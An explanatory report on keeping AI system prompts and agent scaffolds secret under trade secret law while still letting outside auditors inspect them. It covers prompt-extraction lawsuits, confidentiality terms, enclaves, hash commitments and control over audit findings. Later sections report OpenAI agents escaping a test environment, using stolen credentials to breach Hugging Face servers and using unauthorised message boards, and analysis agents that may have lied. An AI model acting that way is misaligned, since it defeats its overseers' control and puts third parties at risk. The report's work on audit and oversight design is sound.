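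Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified its secret, because it had described the prompt with metaphors and hadn't shown it to the court even under seal. Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence alleged only attempts, whereas the statute requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret. It described the episode as a single 15-minute chat in which the system had replied, in various ways, that the question was outside its scope. Pathway added that Mullie, as a Canadian doctor, has no US identification number, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid numbers to open accounts with Pathway.

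Steptoe reports that Doximity, an online network for doctors, made the broader argument that the prompt wasn't secret because the defendants had simply asked the AI for it, as any member of the public could. David Almeling, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works*, similarly said that if an AI system will output a hypothetical soft drink's formula in response to inputs that aren't secret, there is an argument that the formula is readily ascertainable.

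These two defences make a developer's claim difficult whether or not attempts to extract its prompt succeed. If they fail, nobody has acquired the prompt and there is no misappropriation. If they succeed, the defendant can cite that as evidence that the prompt was easy to obtain. The developer can answer this second defence only by showing that the method was improper, because the defence requires that people can readily ascertain the information by *proper* means.

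If its allegations about the borrowed identification number were true, OpenEvidence had a fairly good argument that Pathway used improper means, since the statute lists misrepresentation as one. The argument would be weaker against someone who typed the same questions without an account. OpenEvidence offered limited access to the general public, and Pathway argued that visitors who never clicked to accept the terms of use weren't bound by them.

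A comparison with compiled software also favours developers. A company that sells software can usually keep its source code as a trade secret because customers receive only a compiled version, which is hard to turn back into readable code. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) says courts are likely to apply the precedents on compiled software to AI, but raises the question of how many carefully designed questions it takes to learn a system prompt. The number matters because a prompt that takes an expert months to reconstruct is much more like compiled code than one the model outputs on the second request. Better defences against extraction would therefore help keep the prompt secret and also strengthen the developer's legal claim.

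The courts never had to choose between these arguments. Doximity bought Pathway in 2025, and OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway suit without prejudice, so it could sue again. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled the Veracity case, which concerned the product's answers and not its hidden instructions. Its lawyers reported the settlement on 31 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

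In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence withdrew its trade secret and copyright claims in response to the motion to dismiss. The defendants later admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be submitted, and OpenEvidence's breach of contract claim survived a further motion to dismiss. Steptoe took this as a reason for developers to write strong terms of use. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that the two companies had settled.

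The contract claim lasted longer than the trade secret claim against the same defendant, which is encouraging for a developer considering an audit. An auditor normally signs a negotiated agreement and couldn't plausibly claim to be an ordinary member of the public asking questions.

### Published prompts and leaked code

A developer that publishes its system prompt gives up trade secret protection for that text. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the failures of 2025. A rival can use the ideas in those prompts, although copyright may stop it from copying the wording.

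Publishing one part of a scaffold doesn't end protection for the rest. If the refund company published its prompt but not its orchestration code, the code would remain secret except for anything readers could work out from the prompt. Later versions of the prompt could contain new secrets until the company published them. The company could also publish most of its prompt and hold back the fraud patterns, though readers couldn't then be sure what else it had left out.

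When some developers publish their prompts, they may also weaken other developers' claims. Pathway cited Anthropic's public prompts and argued that OpenEvidence hadn't explained why its own prompts deserved protection. That argument becomes stronger for standard instructions as more companies publish them, though it doesn't make every prompt public knowledge. The refund company would do best to base its claim on the few lines that reflect its own experience.

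A leak is harder to assess because the owner didn't choose to disclose the secret. People who downloaded Claude Code's source after Anthropic accidentally released it in March 2026 hadn't stolen it or broken a promise, but US law also covers secrets acquired "by accident or mistake". A person who learns that the information is a trade secret and got out by mistake can be liable for using it afterwards, unless they had already materially changed their position, for example by building a product on it in good faith. A competitor that had read news reports of the leak would struggle to claim ignorance.

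That rule helps only while the information is still secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered DVD-unlocking code that had spread quickly across the internet. The court said that a secret posted online can remain a secret if the posting is obscure or brief enough that the relevant people don't learn of it. But it found that this code had probably become generally known by the time the industry asked for an injunction, and refused to stop people from republishing it.

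Claude Code looks closer to the DVD code than to an obscure posting. The leak made the news and copies stayed in circulation, so Anthropic would have difficulty claiming that the leaked version as a whole is still secret, although it could still claim copyright in the code. Parts that weren't in the release and later changes could still be trade secrets, and those changes may be considerable because scaffolds change quickly.

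Trade secrets may also become easier to lose without a leak. Lawyers at Weil point out that an AI model can use a product's visible features to generate a plausible version of its hidden parts. If models come to do this easily and reliably, more of what developers now treat as secret could count as readily ascertainable.

### Disclosure to someone who must keep the secret

Trade secret law has always allowed more than one person to know a secret, since owners need employees, suppliers and lawyers who can work with the information. Protection depends on whether the information is *generally* known and whether the owner took reasonable precautions. Sharing is also built into the definition of misappropriation, which covers people who received information under a duty to keep it confidential and then used or disclosed it anyway.

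A lawsuit can also require this kind of disclosure. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence hadn't filed its prompt under seal, which would have let the judge read it without making it public. A developer that refused to let anyone outside the company see its scaffold would therefore struggle to enforce its trade secret rights.

US courts have protected secrets that owners shared in a limited way. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a company had told two businesses it was dealing with how it had modified a furnace for recovering metal from scrap. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this didn't destroy the secret, because the company had told only a limited group, to further its own economic interests. In *Allstate Insurance v. Fougere* (2023), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld Allstate's claim against former insurance agents who had kept spreadsheets of customer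 information. The agents had needed that information for their work, and Weil's lawyers write that Allstate's confidentiality terms and access restrictions helped the information qualify for protection.

Trade secret owners have lost when the recipient had no duty to protect the secret, or no longer had one. The Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their property right in a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. In *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices* (2024), the federal appeals court in Boston rejected a claim because the parties' agreement no longer limited what the defendant could do with the information.

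A signed confidentiality agreement doesn't help if the owner fails to follow it. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the agreement required Convolve to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that information it had disclosed orally was confidential. Convolve didn't do so for some of its disclosures to the disk drive maker Seagate, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost trade secret protection for that information.

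These cases greatly weaken the argument that an audit would by itself end the refund company's trade secret protection. If the company signs a confidentiality agreement with an auditor before sharing its prompt, permission table and code, rivals still don't know what is in them, and the agreement is one of the protective measures that courts look for. Emailing the same files to three possible auditors before any of them signed would be much riskier. One email wouldn't make the files generally known, but a recipient with no duty of confidence could pass them on, and a court might decide that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

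The company may also be better protected from an auditor with a contract than from a tester without one. A researcher who requests refunds as a customer, works out the $100 limit and publishes it has probably done nothing wrong under trade secret law. An auditor that has agreed to keep its findings confidential can't publish the limit, even if it could have discovered it as a customer. So outsiders can still test a company that refuses all audits, and the company may have less control over what they publish.

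### What can still go wrong

The developer still has to trust the auditor to keep its promise. If an auditor's employee posted the fraud patterns online, the refund company could sue the auditor, but fraudsters who had seen the patterns would still know them. The company also might not recover its losses, particularly from a small non-profit evaluator. Once the patterns became generally known, other companies could use them too.

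Confidentiality agreements often expire after a few years. A two-year agreement might be long enough for the orchestration code, which the refund company would probably have rewritten by then. It could be too short for a fraud pattern that still worked in the fifth year, and *Analog Technologies* shows that a court may not protect information after the agreement expires. The agreement also needs to cover everyone who handles the material, because auditors use subcontractors and, increasingly, AI tools. An auditor who pasted the company's code into a public chatbot could send it to another firm that had not agreed to keep it confidential.

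It is harder to control what auditors remember. An engineer who spent a month reading the refund agent's scaffold might later work for a rival and build a similar monitor without copying a line. The company would have to prove that the new employer had misappropriated a trade secret, and the employer could reply that its staff had designed the monitor independently. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. xAI had accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal confidential information, but the judge found that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That case concerned employees, not auditors, but a developer whose auditor joined a competitor would face a similar problem of proof.

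The law also limits what a confidentiality agreement can prevent. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The European Union directive is broader and can protect someone who discloses a secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided they acted to protect the general public interest. If an auditor found an instruction in the refund agent's prompt to lie to customers about their legal rights, the company couldn't rely on trade secret law to keep it from the authorities.

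## How auditors are let in without secrets leaving

A promise of secrecy preserves the refund company's legal claims, but it doesn't stop the company's fraud rules from leaking. Developers can add stronger safeguards, from limits on who may see the material to hardware that runs an auditor's tests without showing either side the other's files. Most of these safeguards also weaken the audit, because they limit what the auditor can see, keep or discuss.

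### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement normally defines the secret material, states what the auditor may use it for and who may see it, and requires the auditor to return or destroy it afterwards. It usually excludes information that is public, that the auditor already had, or that the auditor worked out independently. Those exclusions matter to a specialist who has examined ten other customer-service agents and needs to be free to use that experience.

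How the agreement defines secret material can affect the audit more than any other term. If the refund company defined it as everything the auditor learns on the job, the auditor would need permission to tell anyone that refunds go out when the monitor fails. A narrower definition could cover the prompt, permission table and code but not test results. Developers and evaluators are still arguing over who controls publication.

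Many agreements set a fixed term for ordinary business information but protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret, so that the duty of confidentiality doesn't expire too early. The auditor has to keep track of that duty for years, even after the engineers who did the work have left.

If an auditor breaks the agreement, the company can sue for breach of contract and usually for misappropriation. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US court can order the auditor to stop and award the company its losses and any further profit the auditor made. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The company can't recover those extra damages or its legal fees from an individual contractor if it didn't notify the contractor that the law protects confidential reports to the authorities.

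All of this depends on the company finding out that the auditor was the source of a leak. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to prevent honest mistakes.

### Codenames and silos

Evaluators have their own rules to prevent such mistakes. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels so that staff don't have to remember it. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know which company made it, what it can do, and when METR is evaluating it.

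METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can run it or read its output, and they work in a private copy of METR's agent software. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on the screen outside a meeting room, or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR does *not* have access to a model can reveal something, because refusing to answer the same question about another model then suggests that METR does have access to that one.

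An auditor of the refund company could let two engineers read the fraud rules and give everyone else only a codename. But if only two people had seen the routing code, no colleague could check their conclusion that the code holds refunds when the monitor fails. METR's rules also limit what the public hears from the people who know most about unreleased models. Staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and outside official communications METR asks them to avoid broad remarks, such as that no company is close to having a particular capability.

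### METR's security incidents

METR published its description of these measures in February 2026. METR (2026) later disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and that others had targeted its systems in May.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently turned the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password-like code that gives access to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely use large amounts of credit and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

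The May attackers appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

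In March, METR's silos kept a stolen key from giving access to sensitive models, because the researcher it belonged to had no such access. The silos were less effective in May because someone had put sensitive data outside them, and METR may have escaped harm mainly because the attackers missed the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

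If the refund company's auditor had stored a copy of the fraud rules in a database like that one, the rules could have leaked without anyone breaking a promise. A developer can avoid that risk by having auditors work on the developer's own systems, so that they never need a copy.

### Observers and exclusivity

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's premises or systems with access close to that of staff. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers had received such access at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

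Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The staff can review a handful of models, selected safety evaluations, transcripts and safety documents. The list does not mention the scaffolding of OpenAI's commercial agents.

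Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but reached the same conclusion.

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that proposals under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters attributed this to one unnamed person.

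An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or opening files outside the agreed scope, but not from remembering what was on the screen. The bigger drawback is probably that staff would speak less freely. An engineer at the refund company might tell an auditor that the monitor often times out during the Christmas rush, but keep quiet if a manager were sitting beside them. The observer would also learn which parts of the code the auditor found suspicious, and could warn colleagues before the auditor tested those parts. The company could reduce both problems by letting observers watch for copying but not listen to interviews or report on the auditor's line of inquiry.

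Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once makes it harder for them to carry a secret directly from one developer to another, and means they don't have to keep track of which company told them what. How burdensome the ban is depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Suppose that each of the six companies in the White House accord took teams of that size from three evaluation organisations. A rule against individuals working at two companies at once would mean finding 108 evaluators at a time, which would be difficult but perhaps possible. Applying the rule to whole organisations would require 18 of them, when three large enough ones could otherwise do the work, and OpenAI's first phase has only four organisations.

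Each company could use just one evaluation organisation, but it would lose a second opinion. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several organisations at every company and for evaluators to be able to report where they disagree. An organisation with access to only one company would also have more to lose by criticising it.

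A strict organisation-wide ban would also make it harder to compare companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR drew on internal models from four companies. A ban would have ruled that out if it applied to this kind of access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have such a ban in force, since METR has arrangements with both.

Developers could get much of the protection from narrower rules. An evaluation organisation could assign different people to each company and keep their files apart, as METR already does for separate evaluations. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally restrict the work people can take on after an assignment ends. Even a six-month cooling-off period would be hard on a small non-profit if it applied to the group's only specialist in agent permissions.

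### What employees may tell an auditor

A developer's employees also need to know what they may tell an auditor. In October 2026, this question became part of a public dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

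Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email.

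Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the company was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

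OpenAI disputes this version. It said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR. METR declined to comment.

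OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the violations were, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with auditors. But in Korbak's case, the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time, which matters for any audit.

If employees don't know what they may say, most will probably say as little as possible. Auditors would then miss remarks like the engineer's about the Christmas rush, which are an easy way to find out where to look. The refund company could avoid much of this problem by writing down, before the audit starts, which topics and files its staff may discuss with the auditor and whom to ask about the rest. That would also protect its secrets better than leaving each employee to guess.

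Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules of this kind, and the company strongly agreed with their recommendations, according to an internal memo. OpenAI's November protocols have a section on employee discussions and attestation.

### Inspection without copying

Courts have long let one company's experts read a rival's source code. The federal court for northern California has a model order for patent cases that many litigants use as a starting point. Under this order, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room at its lawyers' office or another agreed place. The other side's experts can search and read the code, but they can't copy it to a device. They may request paper copies of limited portions that they need for court documents. An optional clause lets the owner watch the experts, but only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit the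 code.

The order also restricts people. Before an outside expert sees the material, the owner learns who the expert is and whom they have worked for, and can object. Anyone who reads the other side's most sensitive technical material generally may not help draft patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. This restriction is narrower than a ban on all work for competitors, and an AI developer could adapt it. For example, the refund company could bar its auditor's engineers from building fraud monitors for two years but let them audit as many other agents as they liked.

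A reading room protects the orchestration code better than the fraud patterns, because nobody could memorise thousands of lines of code, but the patterns might be short enough to remember. The company could withhold the patterns until the auditor had explained why it needed them, and then show them to one person.

The room makes some audit work slower and some impossible. A computer with no network connection can't run the refund agent, because the agent has to call a model on another company's servers. The auditor could read the code that decides what happens when the monitor fails, but would have to test it elsewhere and then check that the two copies matched. The auditor would also leave with only notes. If the company later denied that the code had ever paid out refunds without the monitor's approval, the auditor might have no copy to prove otherwise.

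Courts can punish a litigant that hides code or shows the wrong version. An auditor in a voluntary audit can't rely on that threat, and may have to take the company's word that the files it is shown are the ones customers use.

### When the auditor has secrets too

An auditor that works on the developer's computers may reveal its tests to the developer. Suppose the refund company's auditor has 500 fraudulent requests for testing monitors. If the auditor enters them on the company's machine, the company can record them and tune its monitor to catch those 500. The monitor would then pass the next audit without getting better at catching real fraud.

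Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

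*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In the refund audit, the fraud rules are in the first overlap because the company wants to hide them and the auditor needs them. The 500 requests may be in the second overlap because the company needs examples of what its monitor missed to fix the monitor.

Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for evaluators to keep secrets. A test loses much of its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, and developers can build a model to suit a scoring method they know about. Some tests, such as those for cyberattack skills, contain information that could be dangerous if misused. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing methods of outside evaluation do too little to protect evaluators in particular.

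The auditor can reduce the problem by giving the company ten of the requests that the monitor missed and keeping the rest private. But that works only if the company didn't record all 500 during the test.

### Secure enclaves and remote queries

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, can hide each side's files from the other. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read what is running inside. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program loaded in the enclave.

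To use an enclave, the refund company and its auditor would first agree on a test program and read its code. The company would encrypt its scaffold and the auditor would encrypt its 500 requests, so that only the enclave could decrypt them. After checking the attestation, both would send their files. The program would run the requests through the agent and release one agreed result, such as the number of frauds the monitor missed.

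Both sides have to examine the test program because its output can leak secrets. A program that printed the agent's full replies might print the system prompt too. If the program released the result for each request separately, the auditor could design requests to work out the fraud rules one at a time.

An enclave suits testing an agent much better than reading its code. The auditor would learn how many frauds the monitor missed but not why, and couldn't check whether any code enforces the $100 limit. Agents are also awkward to run in an enclave. The refund agent sends every conversation to a rented model, so the test requests would leave the enclave unless the model's supplier also ran the model in one. The company would also have to replace the real payment and email tools with simulated ones.

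The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the enclave is in its own data centre. An auditor with valuable tests might therefore insist that a third party host the machine.

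PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, supports a simpler kind of remote inspection. The auditor writes an analysis using made-up data in the same format as the real data, then sends the code to the company. The company reviews the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. An auditor could count refunds above $100 that no employee approved, for example, without seeing customers' names.

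In this basic form, PySyft protects only the company, which sees what the auditor is asking and could refuse an inconvenient question. The auditor also has to trust that the company used the real data, although combining the software with an enclave could help with both problems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in production. The trials are some evidence that a developer and a government tester can follow the procedure, but not that it would work for a large agent that uses dozens of tools.

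### Checking the prompt later without keeping a copy

An auditor who leaves the prompt in the company's reading room can still check months later that the company is using the same one. The auditor takes away a cryptographic commitment, a short code that depends on every character of the prompt but doesn't reveal it.

The code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string.

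For the refund agent, the check could work like this:

1. The auditor reads the prompt, *p*, in the company's room.
2. A standard program generates a salt, *r*, which is a string of 32 random bytes. It joins the salt to the prompt and computes the hash *C* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *p*).
3. The auditor leaves with *C*. The company keeps the salt and the prompt.
4. Three months later, the auditor arrives unannounced and has the program repeat the calculation with the same salt and the prompt file on the company's live server. If the result equals *C*, the two prompts are identical.

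The salt stops people from guessing the text behind a hash. Suppose the auditor also wanted a commitment to one line of the permission table, "Refund limit: $100". Without a salt, a thief who stole the hash could find the limit in less than a second by trying every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000. With the salt, the thief would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which is not feasible. An attack on the auditor like those on METR would therefore reveal nothing useful about the prompt. The company can't cheat by producing a different salt later, because it would have to find a new salt and an altered prompt that together gave the same hash.

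The check proves only that one file has not changed.

| What the company does after the audit | Does the hash of the prompt file change? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the instruction to check for fraud | Yes |
| Corrects a spelling mistake | Yes, though the change is harmless |
| Has the routing program add a paragraph before each conversation | No |
| Removes the $100 limit from the permission table | No |
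| Switches to a different model | No |

The auditor could hash the permission table and each code file separately. It couldn't hash the rented model, so it would have to rely on the supplier's version number. Frequent updates would also be a problem, because a changed hash doesn't show whether someone corrected a spelling or deleted a safeguard. The auditor would have to read each new version or accept that its conclusions no longer applied.

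Text that the routing program adds at run time is a harder problem. Many agents assemble a prompt for each conversation from a fixed file, the customer's details and other instructions. The file on the server could match the auditor's hash while the model received a different prompt, much as xAI said that upstream code had given Grok unintended instructions.

The company could hash the full text of every request to the model, with a new salt each time, and send the hashes to the auditor every day. The auditor would later pick some requests at random, and the company would have to show the full text and salt for each. If an undisclosed paragraph appeared in 5% of requests, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including it (1 − 0.95^60). The company couldn't remove customers' names before showing the texts, because the texts would no longer match the hashes, so the auditor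 would have to read them in the company's room.

A dishonest company could still send the auditor hashes of clean prompts while sending the model different prompts. But the refund company rents its model, so the model's supplier receives the real text. The supplier could compute its own hash of each request, using a salt sent with the request, and send the hashes directly to the auditor. The company would then need the supplier's help to substitute a clean prompt.

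## Who sets an audit's scope and decides what is published

If the refund company chose the audit's questions and can remove findings from the published report, the public can learn very little from the audit, even if the auditor confirms that the company's prompt hasn't changed. Most outside audits of AI companies are voluntary, so the company and the auditor negotiate the terms, and a company that dislikes them can usually decline the audit.

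### Where a developer can shape an audit

A developer first influences an audit by choosing the auditor. The refund company could hire a firm known for lenient reports, and large AI developers can refuse testing even by a government. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the UK AI Security Institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

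That same month, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the appointment that such evaluations should not work this way.

The developer also has a say in which questions the auditor investigates. The refund company could ask its auditor to measure how many frauds the monitor catches but not test what happens when the monitor doesn't respond. The report would be accurate, but shops might read it as a verdict on the whole agent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around developers' safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. That would make it harder for a company to advertise a safeguard while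 steering the auditor away from it, although the company could respond by claiming less.

Time and access also affect what an audit can find. An auditor with two days could read the permission table but perhaps not the routing code. The company could also provide a test copy of the agent with the monitor set more strictly than it is for real customers.

Once the auditor has a draft, the company may have a right to redact it, a right to approve it, or neither. A right to redact normally covers particular kinds of information, such as trade secrets. A right of approval is much stronger because the company can hold up the whole report until it likes the conclusions and the tone. Even if the company never uses that right, an auditor who expects an objection may leave something out.

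### How METR's terms have changed

METR has published work under several agreements, and the companies have gradually given up some control over METR's text. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November, has the most detailed terms on redaction.

| Engagement | What the evaluator examined | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | A new OpenAI model | OpenAI had to approve METR's text |
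| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports | Anthropic's own reports on whether its models might undermine its work | Anthropic redacted its reports; METR read the full versions and commented on the cuts |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Agents inside four companies | No right to approve the report, but each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently |
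| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in one attack | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

In the sabotage reviews, METR could see passages missing from the published reports and tell readers whether they mattered without revealing Anthropic's secrets. But Anthropic wrote the reports, so it chose most of the evidence and the order of the argument.

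For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR called "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, but it said that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

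The silent exit was probably the most serious weakness. A company could leave for any reason before it approved the release of its information, and the public wouldn't hear about it. Suppose ten companies that sell refund agents join an audit on those terms, and three have monitors that fail. If two of those three leave, the published report will show one failure among eight companies (12.5%) instead of three among ten (30%), even if every sentence in it is correct.

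METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator might reasonably leave out weak claims anyway, but readers can't check how METR decided which claims to omit.

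### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model credits.

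The agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI released them or intended to?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason about what they were doing?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

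The first six questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was sensible, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

The list left out much of what an outsider would want to know about OpenAI's safety. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another.

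OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. In a conference presentation, it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July. The investigators did not cover the earlier message board use or the later compromise.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore had to rely on records of what the model had done and couldn't test how it would behave if the instructions changed.

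OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and said it had not redacted them. The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. It also said the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

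### What OpenAI cut

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some figures, some context about how the main model was trained and used, and part of one agent's name.

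METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Where possible, METR and OpenAI had agreed on wording to describe a redaction at the place where it occurred, and the statement at the front covered all other redactions.

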